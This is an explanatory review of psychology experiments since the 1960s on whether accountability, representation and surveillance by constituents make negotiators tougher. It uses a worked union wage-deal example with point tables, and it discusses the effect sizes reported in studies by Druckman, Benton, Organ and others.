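# Accountability to constituents and the toughness of negotiators who represent others

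## What it means for a negotiator to answer to constituents

A representative negotiates on behalf of other people or organizations, called constituents, as a union officer does for the members, a diplomat for a government or a sales agent for a firm. Representatives usually have to justify a deal to their constituents afterward, and sometimes the constituents watch them negotiate. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have run experiments to find out whether this accountability makes negotiators tougher, that is, whether they make fewer concessions and whether their talks end more often in deadlock (without agreement).

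A union negotiator whose members want a 6% pay rise might agree to 4% with management on a Thursday night. On Sunday she has to explain the 4% to the members, who will vote on the deal and, next spring, on whether she keeps her post. Sunday's meeting can affect what she agrees to on Thursday only because she expects it. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, a study of how people tolerate civilian casualties in war, treats accountability as an expectation, spoken or unspoken, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions. The penalties for a poor justification range from scornful looks to the loss of livelihood, liberty or life.

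If she holds out for a deal that is easier to defend, she may get a strike, and strikes hurt even the winners. In *From Industrial Warfare to Collaboration*, the psychologist Robert Blake (1961) recalled asking the president of a chemical company how a strike there had turned out. "We made them crawl back through the gate on their bellies," the president told him, then added that the company had lost several contracts and that the fight had hurt his family and his own finances. The union's president said that his side had lost and would build up its strength. Blake asked both men what the real problem had been, and neither knew.

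### Four conditions that studies often mix

A negotiator who answers to constituents can face four conditions at once. She represents other people. She may bargain under surveillance, if her constituents sit in on the talks or listen to them. They will judge her afterwards and want her reasons, which is accountability in the narrow sense. Her post, pay or reputation depends on their judgment.

Any of these can occur without the rest. A trustee who settles a claim for an infant represents someone who will not watch the talks and will not ask questions for years at least. Members might follow the talks on a live stream and never call a meeting. A negotiator who retires right after the vote still has to explain herself to the members, but they can withdraw only their respect.

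The separation matters because an experiment can vary several of these conditions at once. Suppose that students who bargain for themselves concede more than students who bargain for a group, where the group will hear a report and then divide up the winnings. The group's negotiators represent someone, have to report and depend on the group for money, so the result can't show which of these made them tougher. Druckman's (1993) statistical review of published bargaining experiments, *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, describes the studies of representation as comparing people who negotiate only for themselves with people who negotiate for a group to which they are accountable, which combines representation and accountability. His category of visibility is mixed in a different way. It compares private talks with talks in front of "teammates or other onlookers", but a teammate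 can hold a concession against a negotiator in a way that a stranger cannot.

### Definitions of accountability

*Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) follows a 1985 paper by Peter Carnevale in defining accountability as the extent to which representatives have to justify their actions and can expect their constituents to evaluate and reward them. This definition covers everything on the list above except surveillance. Constituents may control informal rewards, such as recognition and status, or formal ones, such as promotion and money, though in an experiment the formal rewards can be little more than a few dollars.

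Gelfand and Realo quote a broader definition from Barry Schlenker and Michael Weigold's 1989 work, in which being accountable means being answerable for following the relevant prescriptions for behavior. This definition mentions neither constituents nor rewards. An accountable person pictures the audience's standards and tries to match them.

The two definitions lead to different expectations about bargaining. If accountability means matching the audience's standards, it makes a negotiator tough only when she believes her constituents want toughness. If the members had told her in advance that they could not afford a strike, the same Sunday meeting should make her more willing to settle. A 1978 experiment by Sharon Adelberg and Daniel Batson, which Gelfand and Realo cite, fits this reading. Participants had to allocate help, and the accountable ones were more likely to use the rule they thought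 would please their constituents than the rule that would have done the most good.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of research on judgment and choice, divides accountability into smaller components: other people are present, they can identify who did what, they will evaluate it, and they expect reasons for it. Presence does not require a shared room. *Supportive Accountability*, a paper on online health programmes, also counts contact by telephone or email, whether live or delayed. The four conditions above leave out identifiability because a lone union negotiator is always identifiable. But when a team of eight bargains for the union, its members may never learn which negotiator gave way on pay.

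These components can have different effects, as Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) showed in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, using a task unrelated to negotiation. In one experiment, 150 students wrote an essay on whether the United States should explore Saturn and then graded it themselves on an 11-point scale. A third of them expected to defend their grades to a reader who knew their names, and their grades averaged 7.21. Another third had to write a defense for the same reader anonymously, and averaged 7.94. The rest, who had nothing to defend, averaged 8.27. The identified students graded themselves lower, but the anonymous students did not differ reliably from those who had nothing to defend. A further experiment traced the effect of being identifiable to the expectation of being evaluated.

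Accountability made people more modest in this study, but it is uncertain how far that carries over to a union hall. The reader had no power over the students and no known opinion of their essays, while union members have both power and opinions. Participants in any experiment of this kind may also understand their situation differently from how the experimenter described it. Here, of the 44 students in the group with nothing to defend who answered a question about it, 16 believed that they would have to explain their grades.

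### A wage deal in numbers

Suppose the factory talks cover the pay rise and how many days' notice management must give before changing a worker's shift. The members care more about pay, and management cares more about its freedom to reschedule. The points below show how much each result is worth to each side. They are invented, like those experimenters hand out.

| Pay rise | Union's points | Management's points | Notice of shift changes | Union's points | Management's points |
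|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 40 | 2 days | 0 | 80 |
| 3% | 20 | 30 | 4 days | 10 | 60 |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 6 days | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | 60 | 10 | 8 days | 30 | 20 |
| 6% | 80 | 0 | 10 days | 40 | 0 |

The union opens by demanding 6% and ten days, and management opens by offering 2% and two days. Each opening package is worth 120 points to the side that proposes it and nothing to the other. If the union makes a concession by coming down from 6% to 5%, it loses 20 points and management gains 10. If it comes down from ten days to eight instead, it loses only 10 points and management gains 20. If neither side moves far enough, the talks end in deadlock and, for simplicity, each side gets zero.

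The obvious compromise is to split both issues down the middle, at 4% and six days. Each side then gets 60 points, so the joint outcome, the sum of what both gain, is 120. If the union instead takes the whole 6% and leaves notice at two days, each side gets 80 points and the joint outcome is 160.

Negotiation is integrative when it covers several issues and allows such trades. In distributive negotiation, one side's gain is the other's equal loss, so there is nothing to trade. The factory talks would become distributive if management's priorities matched the union's. Management's points would then run from 80 down to 0 on pay and from 40 down to 0 on notice, and the two sides' combined points would be 120 for every package.

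Both deals are four steps below the union's opening demand. In the split, the union gives up two steps on pay and two on notice, and in the trade it gives up all four on notice. The split loses the union 60 points and the trade only 40. A member who hears on Sunday that the union won its whole pay claim and got nothing on shifts may not think the trade is the better deal, although it is by the union's own points. A negotiator who expects that objection has a reason to prefer the split.

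### How a typical experiment runs

Most experiments put people into some version of this situation. Druckman describes the usual procedure. Participants receive a background briefing, study the issues, prepare, and then negotiate. They argue as well as trade concessions. Afterwards they report their reactions, commonly on a questionnaire, and the experimenter explains the study. The procedure usually takes two hours or less.

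In a factory version, one student would get the union's columns of the table and another would get management's, and neither would see the other's points. To study accountability, the experimenter would randomly choose half of the union negotiators and tell them that a committee of fellow students would question them about the deal and decide how much of a cash prize they keep. The other half would hear nothing about a committee.

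The researchers then record whether the pair agreed, how far each negotiator moved from their opening position and how long the talks took. If the task has several issues, they can add up the joint outcome. Some also count contentious tactics, which Gelfand and Realo say include threats, commitments to a position, persuasive arguments and efforts to dominate the other party.

These measures can disagree. A union negotiator who gets 6% and two days has conceded fewer points than one who splits the difference, yet both sides are better off. A low concession score can come from stubbornness or skill, and the joint outcome helps distinguish the two. Time is also hard to interpret, because two careful negotiators may spend an hour finding a trade that two hasty ones miss.

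Researchers have also used the method widely outside bargaining. In the supplement to their review of the field, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) list 211 studies of accountability published up to 2016. These studies contain 266 experiments and cover subjects as varied as negotiation by representatives, auditing and youth soccer.

### The prediction, and Blake and Mouton's stronger claim

The prediction that researchers have tested since the 1960s rests on a short chain of reasoning. Constituents control things that the representative wants. She may not know exactly what they would accept, but she supposes that they want to win. So she holds to her demands and turns to threats and fixed positions. The talks drag on, more of them end in deadlock, and where a trade was available she is likely to miss it. (Dual-concern theory, which explains a negotiator's strategy by her concern for each side's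 outcome, later made that last step conditional.)

Blake and his colleague Jane Mouton made the stronger claim that loyalty to the group is the main cause of competitive bargaining by representatives. Their evidence came from 30 experiments that, according to Blake, they had run by 1961 with about 1,000 adults from industrial organizations, in more than 150 groups. Each experiment lasted two weeks. A group first spent 10 to 13 hours together, long enough to develop its own goals and hierarchy, which made it much more like a real constituency than a committee of strangers would be. It then competed with another group to produce the better solution to a problem all the members knew, and representatives of the two groups met to decide which had won.

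Blake reported that in these meetings "deadlock is the most likely result." Representatives rarely judged the two solutions objectively when doing so would have made their own group lose, so an impartial judge had to decide. Blake and Mouton summarized the findings the same year in *Reactions to Intergroup Competition Under Win-Lose Conditions* and applied them to an actual conflict between a management and a union. Nearly three decades later, they still held that belonging to a group "exerts a vast influence" on how individuals behave. Druckman quotes this passage and objects that other features of the situation, such as how representatives prepare, also contribute.

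The deadlocks are less surprising given that the two representatives had to name one winner, which left them nothing to split or trade. Blake chose this task because he wanted to show win-lose conflict clearly, and he granted that a task with room for compromise might, in a sense, be closer to ordinary relations between unions and managements. His deadlock rate is therefore a poor guide to wage talks that can settle on a compromise such as 4%.

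Blake's account of the representative's thinking has lasted better. The group treats a representative who wins as a hero and one who gives in and loses as a traitor. Deadlock brings no glory, but it avoids what he called the traitor trap. He warned that managers facing a stubborn union officer tend to see a hostile personality, when they should look at the group behind the officer and how it treats people who come back with less than it wanted.

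A negotiator may bargain hard out of loyalty to her constituents or out of fear that they will call her a traitor. Loyalty comes with representing a group and needs no audience, but the fear depends on constituents finding out what she did, judging it and thinking less of her. When nobody can learn who gave in, she should soften if fear was making her tough, but bargain just as hard if loyalty is enough. Blake's experiments could not separate the two explanations because his representatives all had a group to go back to.

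## The first experiments on answerable representatives, 1967 to 1974

Apart from loyalty and fear, Blake's representatives may also have been stubborn because their groups had spent hours preparing together before the two sides met. In *Dogmatism, prenegotiation experience, and simulated group representation as determinants of dyadic behavior*, Druckman (1967) varied preparation and representation separately. He simulated collective bargaining and assigned people to roles based on their extreme scores on a scale of attitudes toward labor and management. Some bargained for a simulated organization and others for themselves. Some planned strategy beforehand with their own side, while others discussed the issues with the opposing side. He also sorted people by dogmatism, roughly how closed-minded they were. This made eight combinations, with 15 pairs in each.

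Bargainers who had planned with their own side resisted compromise more on all four of his measures, as did dogmatic bargainers. Representing an organization made no significant difference. Druckman's 1993 review reports its effect size as a correlation (r) of .05, where 0 would mean that representing had no bearing on how far people yielded and 1 would mean that it fully determined their yielding.

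With 120 pairs, Druckman would probably have noticed a large effect, so the result counts against Blake and Mouton's claim that loyalty to the group is the main cause of competitive bargaining. It doesn't count against fear, because Druckman's representatives had no superiors to answer to. They may not have felt much loyalty either, since their organization existed only in a briefing. One finding does point toward accountability. How much people yielded on an issue was related to how defensible they thought their opening position on it was, and defensibility ought to matter more when negotiators have to defend their position to someone.

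### Delegates and leaders

In *Negotiation in Leader and Delegate Groups*, a research bulletin that became a journal article in 1968, Hermann and Kogan (1967) gave some bargainers a superior. Leaders negotiated with leaders and delegates with delegates, in ten groups of each, matched on their initial positions. Hermann and Kogan expected the leaders to finish sooner and deadlock less often because they had more authority and room to move, but the results supported neither prediction.

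Groups of delegates more often compromised and ended near the average of their starting positions. Groups of leaders were more likely to adopt one party's position outright, and their decisions were riskier than their starting positions.

In a follow-up, *Negotiation by Leaders in the Presence of Their Delegates and by Delegates*, Kogan, Lamm and Trommsdorff (1969) used the choice-dilemmas task, a set of imaginary decisions between a safe course and a risky one. They brought in eight people at a time, formed four pairs and randomly gave one member of each pair the title of leader, so each delegate's superior was a fellow participant. Each pair agreed on answers to half of the items, and then all the leaders met together and all the delegates met together.

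Druckman's review counts the 1968 experiment as evidence that delegates yield less than leaders, with an r of .39, but this is hard to reconcile with the delegates' meeting in the middle. If two sides start at 2% and 6%, they move four points in total whether they settle at 4%, with each side moving two, or at 6%, with one side moving all four. Dividing the movement evenly, as the delegates did, hardly looks tougher. The figure may reflect the leaders' shift toward risk, which took them away from their starting average. It also rests on only 20 groups, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about nine times in a hundred if rank made no difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate accountability, because delegates both answer to a superior and have less authority to decide.

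### Experiments that made some bargainers accountable

Gruder (1971), in *Relationships with opponent and partner in mixed-motive bargaining*, varied accountability directly. Bargaining is mixed-motive when both sides want an agreement but each wants a different one. The 96 participants took part in a distributive negotiation with an opponent whose moves seemed either exploitative or fair. Accountable bargainers yielded less (r = .24 on one measure and .34 on another). They also thought their constituents cared more about winning than they did themselves. Facing an opponent who seemed exploitative made bargainers tougher than being accountable did (r = .54).

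In the same year Neil Vidmar studied what mediators contribute and compared negotiators who represented groups with people who met for a discussion and represented nobody. Druckman gives the difference in yielding between the two as .29. This difference could come from representing a group or from the task, because people who have come to discuss a problem may never think of it as a contest in which to hold out.

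Alan Benton's 1972 experiment, reported in a two-page paper in the proceedings of a psychology convention, avoided this difficulty and is a good model of how to isolate accountability. Everyone in it was a representative, and Benton made only some of them accountable to their constituents. In the factory example, all the union negotiators would speak for the members, but only some would have a Sunday meeting to face. Any difference between the two groups would then come from the meeting, since both would have members to be loyal to.

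He also paired representatives of the same kind, so that accountable ones bargained only with each other. This makes differences between the kinds easier to detect, because a refusal from one side can harden the other. But it can't show how an accountable negotiator would fare against someone who answers to nobody.

The task was distributive, so nobody could make up for a concession on one issue with a gain on another. According to Gelfand and Realo, the accountable representatives took longer to finish, rejected more offers and made fewer concessions, and their results were more unequal. These four signs of toughness are not independent, since each rejected offer means another round, which takes time.

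The unequal results are the most interesting of the four. Holding out helped some accountable representatives at the expense of others. When two of them settled unequally, one went back to constituents with the smaller share, which is what an accountable person would want to avoid.

The evidence that Benton's accountable representatives conceded less is not strong. Druckman reports a statistic for yielding that corresponds to an r of .26. If accountability had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about nine times in a hundred, and researchers usually require fewer than five. Benton's sample was small, so a real effect of moderate size could easily have failed to meet that standard.

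In the same year, Richard Klimoski used a much larger sample to compare bargainers whose constituents would evaluate their performance with bargainers who faced no evaluation. The effect of evaluation was statistically significant but small (r = .16), accounting for about 2.5% of the variation in how far people yielded. Klimoski also varied how groups prepared, and those that had only studied the issues took as long to agree as those that had planned a strategy. Druckman suspected that Klimoski had made both kinds of group equally cohesive. If so, a close-knit group may slow its negotiator down whether or not it has planned a strategy.

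Klimoski and Ash published another experiment on distributive bargaining in 1974. Gelfand and Realo count it among the experiments in which accountability made bargainers more reluctant to concede. Druckman's review does not include it.

### Why an obvious compromise helps

Benton and Druckman's 1973 paper on salient solutions added a feature of the bargaining problem itself. A solution is salient when it stands out so clearly that both sides can expect to end there. They compared bargainers who were accountable to a teammate with others who were not, and the accountable ones yielded less, with an r of .32. Since the unaccountable bargainers were not representatives at all, the comparison combines representation with accountability. (Gelfand and Realo attribute to this paper an experiment on constituents' instructions that appears to be the one in Benton and Druckman (1974), in *Constituent's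 Bargaining Orientation and Intergroup Negotiations*.)

Druckman later concluded that representatives compromise less when no salient solution is available. The wage talks show why that is plausible. Suppose the union has come down to 5% and management has come up to 3%. If the union's negotiator now offers 4.6%, a member can ask why she didn't stop at 4.8%, and management can reasonably hope that she will soon offer 4.4%, because nothing marks 4.6% as her last step. If she offers 4% instead, she has a better answer to both, because it is halfway between the two opening positions. She can tell the members that management moved exactly as far as she did and that few negotiators would have got more. She therefore looks less weak than she would have at 4.6%, even though she has conceded more.

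The protection has limits. Members who think they are owed 6% will not be persuaded by the fact that 4% lies in the middle. An obvious compromise can also be a poor one, like the even split in the earlier table of points, and a representative who chooses it because it is easy to defend may stop looking for a better trade.

Hermann and Kogan's delegates behaved much as this reasoning predicts. The delegates, who had superiors, converged on the average, while the leaders, who were freer, often did not. Druckman is inconsistent about this case. He says the delegates yielded less partly because they had an option that let them agree without giving up too much. But in the same paragraph he concludes that representatives yield less when no such option exists, and only this conclusion fits the reasoning about 4%.

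### What each study compared

A positive r in the table means that the first group named in the second column yielded less than the other.

| Study | Groups compared | What differed | r for yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druckman, 1967 | Bargaining for an organization or for oneself | Representation | .05 |
| Hermann and Kogan, 1968 | Delegates or leaders | Accountability and authority | .39 |
| Gruder, 1971 | Accountable or unaccountable bargainers | Accountability | .24 and .34 |
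| Vidmar, 1971 | Negotiating for a group or discussing | Representation and type of task | .29 |
| Benton, 1972 | Accountable or unaccountable representatives | Accountability | .26 |
| Klimoski, 1972 | Constituents evaluate performance or do not | Accountability | .16 |
| Benton and Druckman, 1973 | Accountable to a teammate or not | Representation and accountability | .32 |
| Klimoski and Ash, 1974 | Accountable or unaccountable bargainers | Accountability | none in Druckman's review |

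Druckman later pooled most of these results under "group representation", although the studies tested different things. None of the eight studies appears among his studies of visibility, so they provide little evidence about surveillance. "Accountability" may also cover more than having to give reasons, because constituents who judge a representative often also control the rewards.

The table does not establish whether representing others has any effect before somebody asks for an explanation. The 1967 experiment suggests that it has none, but it is the only one of the eight that varied representation alone. In a 1971 experiment by Richard Rozelle and Druckman, people who represented a laboratory team yielded less than people who represented themselves (r = .33). A team in the laboratory may inspire more loyalty than an organization on paper, or its members may be more likely to ask what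 happened.

### Slow agreement and deadlock

Gelfand and Realo conclude from this research that accountability makes agreement harder to reach. That could mean agreement comes later or not at all, and the early evidence for delay is much stronger. Benton's accountable representatives took longer to finish, but their unequal results suggest that many of them did reach agreement, because a deadlock usually leaves both sides equally with nothing.

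Hermann and Kogan's prediction about deadlock failed, and delegates' and leaders' talks did not differ in average length either. But Druckman reports that delegates' talks tended to be either short or long, while leaders' talks fell in between. Delegates whose talks ran long were less satisfied with their leaders, less committed to their own side's decisions and less happy with the final agreement. Yet long talks could end in the same compromises as short ones.

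The way researchers record time can blur the distinction further. In a 1969 study of time pressure, Komorita and Barnes allowed 12 rounds and gave pairs that had not agreed by then a score of 13, so a deadlock looked like an agreement reached one round after the limit. Suppose that accountable pairs in such a study averaged 11 rounds and the others 9. The accountable pairs might all have settled in about 11 rounds, or half might have settled in about 9 while the rest deadlocked and scored 13. Those outcomes would be very different for a union and a company, since only deadlock is likely to mean a strike.

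The same caution applies to concessions. A negotiator who concedes in small steps will have a low concession score halfway through the talks. She may still sign at 4%, and her slow pace leads to deadlock only if time runs out first.

### What students and short tasks can show

Participants in these experiments were typically students. Benton and Druckman's 1974 experiment, for example, used 80 pairs of female undergraduates. When an experimenter assigns accountability at random, the accountable and unaccountable negotiators should be alike in temperament and skill, so a reliable difference in how much they yield is good evidence that accountability caused it. Records of real wage talks rarely allow that inference, because unions may pick their toughest members for the jobs with the most scrutiny.

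The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less certain. Druckman suggests that laboratory experiments may underestimate it. They might do so because the strangers a student represents can't vote the student out of office. But students also lack some reasons for restraint, which could make the laboratory effect too large. A union officer will probably face the same manager again next year and has learned from experience what the members will tolerate, whereas a student who has just become a representative may fall back on a stereotype of how representatives behave.

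The effect may also depend on how much the two sides' interests conflict. A later dissertation, *The influence of conflict of interest, value dissensus, and accountability*, had 96 men play representatives of two factions dividing $40,000 among four programs for prisoners. A sharper conflict of interest strongly affected the talks when accountability was high, but not when it was low. This result is tentative because there were only six pairs in each of the eight combinations of conditions.

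Short tasks reproduce the consequences of deadlock least well. A student who fails to agree loses some points or a little money and can leave within two hours. A union negotiator would have to explain to the members why they are on strike. That prospect could push her toward a settlement, while the members' disapproval of a low offer pushes her away from one.

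## What representatives think their constituents want, 1971 to 1992

In many of the early experiments, the constituents gave no instructions about how to bargain, so the representative had to guess what they wanted. That guess may explain her toughness better than representing somebody does. *On the effects of group representation*, a comment published in 1971, examined how the groups were set up in Druckman's 1967 experiment and in Vidmar's. It concluded that neither showed unambiguously that representation in itself affects how people negotiate.

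Researchers came to think instead that accountability makes representatives do whatever they expect their constituents to approve of. In this view, it makes them tough because many assume, unless told otherwise, that their constituents want toughness. Gelfand and Realo connect this assumption to a 1976 theory by Adams about people, such as sales agents and recruiters, who deal with outsiders on behalf of an organization. The organization and the outsiders both try to influence them, but the organization controls their rewards.

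This reading predicts that accountability will make a representative more willing to settle if her constituents have told her that they want a settlement.

### A demand to win, a request to cooperate, or silence

Benton and Druckman tested the prediction in their 1974 experiment with 80 pairs of female undergraduates. Some representatives learned that their constituents expected them to win, some learned that their constituents expected cooperation, and some heard nothing about their constituents' expectations. The constituents also decided how to divide the rewards from the negotiation, so representatives had a financial reason to please them.

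Representatives whose constituents expected a win set themselves competitive goals and rejected more offers, while those whose constituents expected cooperation competed less. Druckman reports the difference in how much the two groups yielded as an r of .26, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in forty. Representatives who heard nothing from their constituents bargained much like those who had heard a demand to win.

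The best-known result is that representatives negotiated similarly whether their constituents were silent or demanded a win, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that asking for cooperation had an effect. Druckman's statistics fit an experiment with five conditions, which would leave about 16 pairs in each. With so few pairs, a moderate difference between silence and a demand to win could easily have gone undetected.

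Benton and Druckman also found that cooperative pressure on even one of the two representatives reduced competition. This suggests that a pair may need only one side to start conceding. Suppose the company's board wants a settlement while the union's members want a win. Management's negotiator might raise her offer from 3% to 4% early on, and the union's negotiator could then accept a figure she can present to her members as a victory.

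A representative may also respond to what the other side's constituents want, regardless of how that side's negotiator behaves. Wall (1977), in *Intergroup Bargaining*, used a design that can separate these explanations. Each participant represented a constituent, and the experimenter played that constituent, the opposing representative and the opposing constituent. Wall could therefore change the opposing constituent's announced stance without changing how the opposing representative bargained.

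Druckman, who worked on both papers, lists the experiment on constituents' expectations under 1974, not 1973, which confirms that Gelfand and Realo cited the wrong paper.

### Orders from superiors

Organ found a much larger effect in his 1971 experiment, *Some variables affecting boundary role behavior*. Just before the talks, representatives received a message from constituents who ranked above them in a simulated organization. The message favored either a competitive or a cooperative approach and linked it to a negotiating strategy. According to Druckman, representatives who received the competitive message yielded far less (r = .66). The message thus accounted for about 44% of the variation in yielding.

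Organ also varied whether the constituents watched. Representatives yielded less when watched, but this effect (r = .27, or about 7% of the variation) was much smaller than the effect of what the constituents asked for. The comparison is slightly uneven, since an explicit message from a superior is a stronger intervention than an audience.

Druckman contrasts Organ's result with that of his own 1967 experiment, in which people's existing competitive or cooperative attitudes had a much weaker effect on yielding (r = .21). Organ's representatives had just received directions and a strategy, and had a superior who wanted them to use it.

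This also makes Organ's result harder to interpret. A representative who receives a strategy from a superior may follow it because that is her job, not because she expects to be evaluated later. An experimenter could test this by sending the same message to two groups of representatives and telling only one group that they would have to justify the result. If both groups followed the message equally closely, they would be treating it as an order. If the accountable group followed it more closely, the wish for approval would be a better explanation.

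Weaker hints about what constituents want may have little effect. In a University of Maryland dissertation, *Negotiation Behavior by Elected and Appointed Representatives Serving as Group Leaders*, each of 80 participants discussed a human relations issue with four people secretly working for the experimenter, and the group settled on a position. The participant then became the group's representative and learned that the group was either strongly or weakly committed to its position. Weak commitment was supposed to leave more room for compromise, but the experiment produced no conclusive evidence that it did.

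This is at best mild evidence against the approval reading. Nearly four times in ten, an experiment with 80 participants would miss an effect as large as the one Benton and Druckman found. Constituents can also be weakly committed to a position without wanting their representative to cooperate. Union members, for example, may have no strong view on whether the pay claim should be 5% or 6% and still want their negotiator to beat management.

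### Why representatives might expect toughness

The most direct evidence about what representatives assume comes from Gruder's accountable bargainers, who thought their constituents wanted to win more than they themselves did. A representative like this would settle if she were bargaining for herself, but she holds out because she thinks her constituents would not settle.

Gruder's result does not show that a representative is wrong about her constituents. Constituents who never meet the other side may well care more about winning than a representative who has spent an hour talking to it. Alternatively, every member of a group might privately accept 4% but believe the others want a fight. Asking the constituents would distinguish these cases. It also matters when representatives are asked what their constituents want, because one who has already bargained hard may find it convenient to say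 that her constituents wanted her to.

Real constituents push their representatives toward collaboration as well as competition. *Ethnocentrism, Group Cohesion, and Constituent Pressure on Negotiators in Intergroup Conflict* reports a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources among 32 groups of four male students. Pairs of groups negotiated through representatives, and the researchers measured constituent pressure in both directions. In the questionnaire answers, this pressure was related to the groups' cohesion and to their ethnocentrism, roughly favoring one's own group over others. A representative who has just spent time with a close-knit group may therefore have better grounds for her expectations than a student whose constituents are strangers.

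She may also bargain hard without believing that her constituents want it, just to avoid Blake's traitor trap. Suppose the union negotiator would lose 10 points of standing if she settled early when the members wanted a fight, but only 3 if she held out when they wanted a settlement. Holding out is then safer whenever she thinks there is more than a 23% chance that they want a fight. She could believe they probably want to settle and still refuse 4%.

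An observer could not tell from her concessions alone whether she had misjudged the members or was protecting herself against the worse mistake. Gruder's evidence is valuable because it covers what representatives believed as well as what they did.

Constituents' trust should matter if representatives are protecting themselves. A negotiator whose members trust her can bring back 4% and expect them to assume that she got what she could, but one whose members doubt her loyalty has to prove it, and a long fight is an obvious way to do so. Wall studied this in a 1975 experiment, *Effects of constituent trust and representative bargaining orientation in intergroup bargaining*. The figures Druckman takes from it compare a persuasive bargaining orientation with a cooperative one, and the effects on yielding range from .28 to .51 over four measures. These effects are large, but they come from a small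 sample and don't measure the effect of trust.

The Maryland dissertation comes closer to testing trust. Half of its representatives were elected by their group and half were appointed, and the elected ones yielded more. The proposed explanation is that elected representatives felt they had higher standing in the group, so they could compromise without fearing the members' censure. But an election may also make representatives feel they have more authority to decide, which could make them more flexible even if they gave no thought to the members' trust.

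### What would count against the approval reading

Researchers sometimes cite a 1992 paper by Enzle, Harvey and Wright as a contrary result. The approval reading combines a general claim, that accountable people do what they expect their constituents to approve of, with the claim that representatives usually expect constituents to want toughness. Whether a contrary result damages the reading depends on which claim it contradicts.

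If representatives without instructions bargained no harder in an experiment than people who negotiate for themselves, that would count against the second claim, at least for those participants and that task. The first claim could still be true, because the representatives may have thought that their constituents would be happy with a quick and fair settlement. Gelfand and Realo defend the first claim similarly, arguing that representatives without instructions follow the norms they grew up with, which in some cultures favor cooperation.

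This flexibility is also a weakness. If researchers infer what representatives expected from how they bargained, they can say that tough representatives thought their constituents wanted toughness and soft ones thought they wanted softness, so no result could prove them wrong. They have to measure the expectation separately, preferably before the talks begin. It would then count strongly against the approval reading if representatives held out even though they knew their constituents wanted cooperation and would have to answer to them, but Benton and Druckman found the opposite.

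### Does silence send a message?

Representatives who heard nothing from their constituents bargained like those who had been told to win. They may have assumed from the start that constituents want toughness, and silence gave them no reason to think otherwise. Or they may have inferred this from the silence, reasoning that constituents who wanted cooperation would have said so.

Suppose the union negotiator initially thinks there is a 70% chance that her members want a fight. If they cannot reach her before the talks, she learns nothing from their silence, so her estimate should stay at 70%.

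Now suppose the members could have sent her a message. She thinks members who want a fight would stay silent 60% of the time, because they assume she knows what they want. Members who want a settlement would stay silent only 30% of the time, because they would be anxious to stop a strike. In 100 such situations, she would expect silence 42 times from members who want a fight and 9 times from members who want a settlement. If she hears nothing, she should therefore raise her estimate that they want a fight from 70% to about 82%.

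An experiment could separate the two explanations by making all the representatives accountable and giving none instructions. Half would know that their constituents could have sent a message but chose not to, and the other half would know that their constituents never had the chance. If the first half bargained harder, that would mean they were treating silence as a message. If both halves bargained equally hard, a prior assumption would be the more likely explanation, especially if the representatives had said beforehand that they expected their constituents to want a win.

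Students may bargain hard just because the task looks like a contest, so the experiment would also need some negotiators who answer to nobody. Benton and Druckman's 1973 result suggests that the contest-like task is not the whole explanation, although only the accountable bargainers in their study represented anyone.

Under either explanation, constituents who want a settlement could keep evaluating their representative and simply say before the talks that they want to settle. Gelfand and Realo note that several researchers, including Organ, instead advised representatives to escape the pressure of evaluation. Stating a clear preference is harder for a divided group, which may send mixed messages, and *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a review of the research, reports that hawkish constituents influence representatives more than dovish ones do.

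## Being watched compared with being answerable, 1979 to 1986

Constituents can also put pressure on a representative by watching her negotiate, even if they never tell her what they want. Organ's representatives yielded less when their superiors watched, but most of the early experimenters kept constituents away from the talks and studied how representatives negotiated when they expected their constituents to judge them. From 1979, the psychologists Peter Carnevale and Dean Pruitt and various colleagues studied the effect of being watched.

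Watching and later judgment can each be present or absent, which makes four situations. The union negotiator might bargain in private or on a live stream for the members, and either way she might or might not have to explain the deal to them at a meeting on Sunday. To isolate the effect of watching, an experimenter has to compare private talks with streamed talks when no meeting follows either.

Researchers need to measure the effect of watching both with and without a later meeting, because the two pressures may strengthen each other. Suppose union negotiators make an average of four threats in private talks that nobody will ask about, six in private talks followed by a meeting, five if the members only watch, and ten if the members watch and then meet. Watching adds one threat when there is no meeting and four when there is. A researcher who studied only negotiators with a meeting ahead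 of them would attribute all four to watching alone, although three of them depend on the meeting.

### Constituents at the talks

In *Looking Tough* (1979), Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton compared representatives who were watched by their constituents with representatives who negotiated unobserved. The watched representatives relied more on contentious tactics and reached lower joint outcomes. Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton suggested that constituents might therefore gain by not monitoring the person who bargains for them. Druckman's review does not include the experiment.

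In the wage talks, being watched could leave the members worse off. If both negotiators have an audience and so fight over each issue, they might split both and get 60 points each, when a trade would have given each side 80. The union could make up the loss if its negotiator used the pressure of her audience to win one more step on pay, since a deal at 5% and six days is worth 80 points to the union and 50 to management. But the trade would have given the union the same 80 points without a fight, and if the fight also led to deadlock one time in ten, the union's average would drop to 72.

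McGraw Hill's *Chapter Summary*, a study aid for a negotiation textbook, recommends that negotiators who want to limit their concessions let their constituents see their actions, because the other party will then recognize that their position is hard to change. It also recommends cutting off this visibility to make both sides more likely to concede.

This advice is compatible with the 1979 result. In a distributive negotiation, an audience can help a negotiator whose opponent has none, because the opponent can then concede more easily than she can. If management's board is watching too, neither negotiator can easily back down. And where the two sides could trade, a negotiator who has made it hard to give up notice of shift changes has also made it hard to exchange that notice for pay.

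### Men and women under surveillance

Pruitt, Carnevale, Forcey and Van Slyck studied surveillance again in *Gender Effects in Negotiation* (1986). Druckman reports two effects of surveillance on yielding from this experiment (r = .29 and .28), about the same size as in Organ's.

Men and women did not respond to surveillance in the same way, according to Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, in *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Carnevale's career. Men used contentious tactics when their constituents watched. When nobody watched, women were more contentious than men. (The review credits this result to a different 1986 paper, by Carnevale and Edward Lawler, but that paper is about time pressure, and the result matches the subject of *Gender Effects in Negotiation*.)

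The approval reading could explain this. If being watched makes representatives more eager to do what their constituents expect, and they think constituents expect men to be tough and women to be accommodating, then an audience should make men tougher and women more accommodating. Being watched would then make representatives tougher only when they believed their constituents expected toughness.

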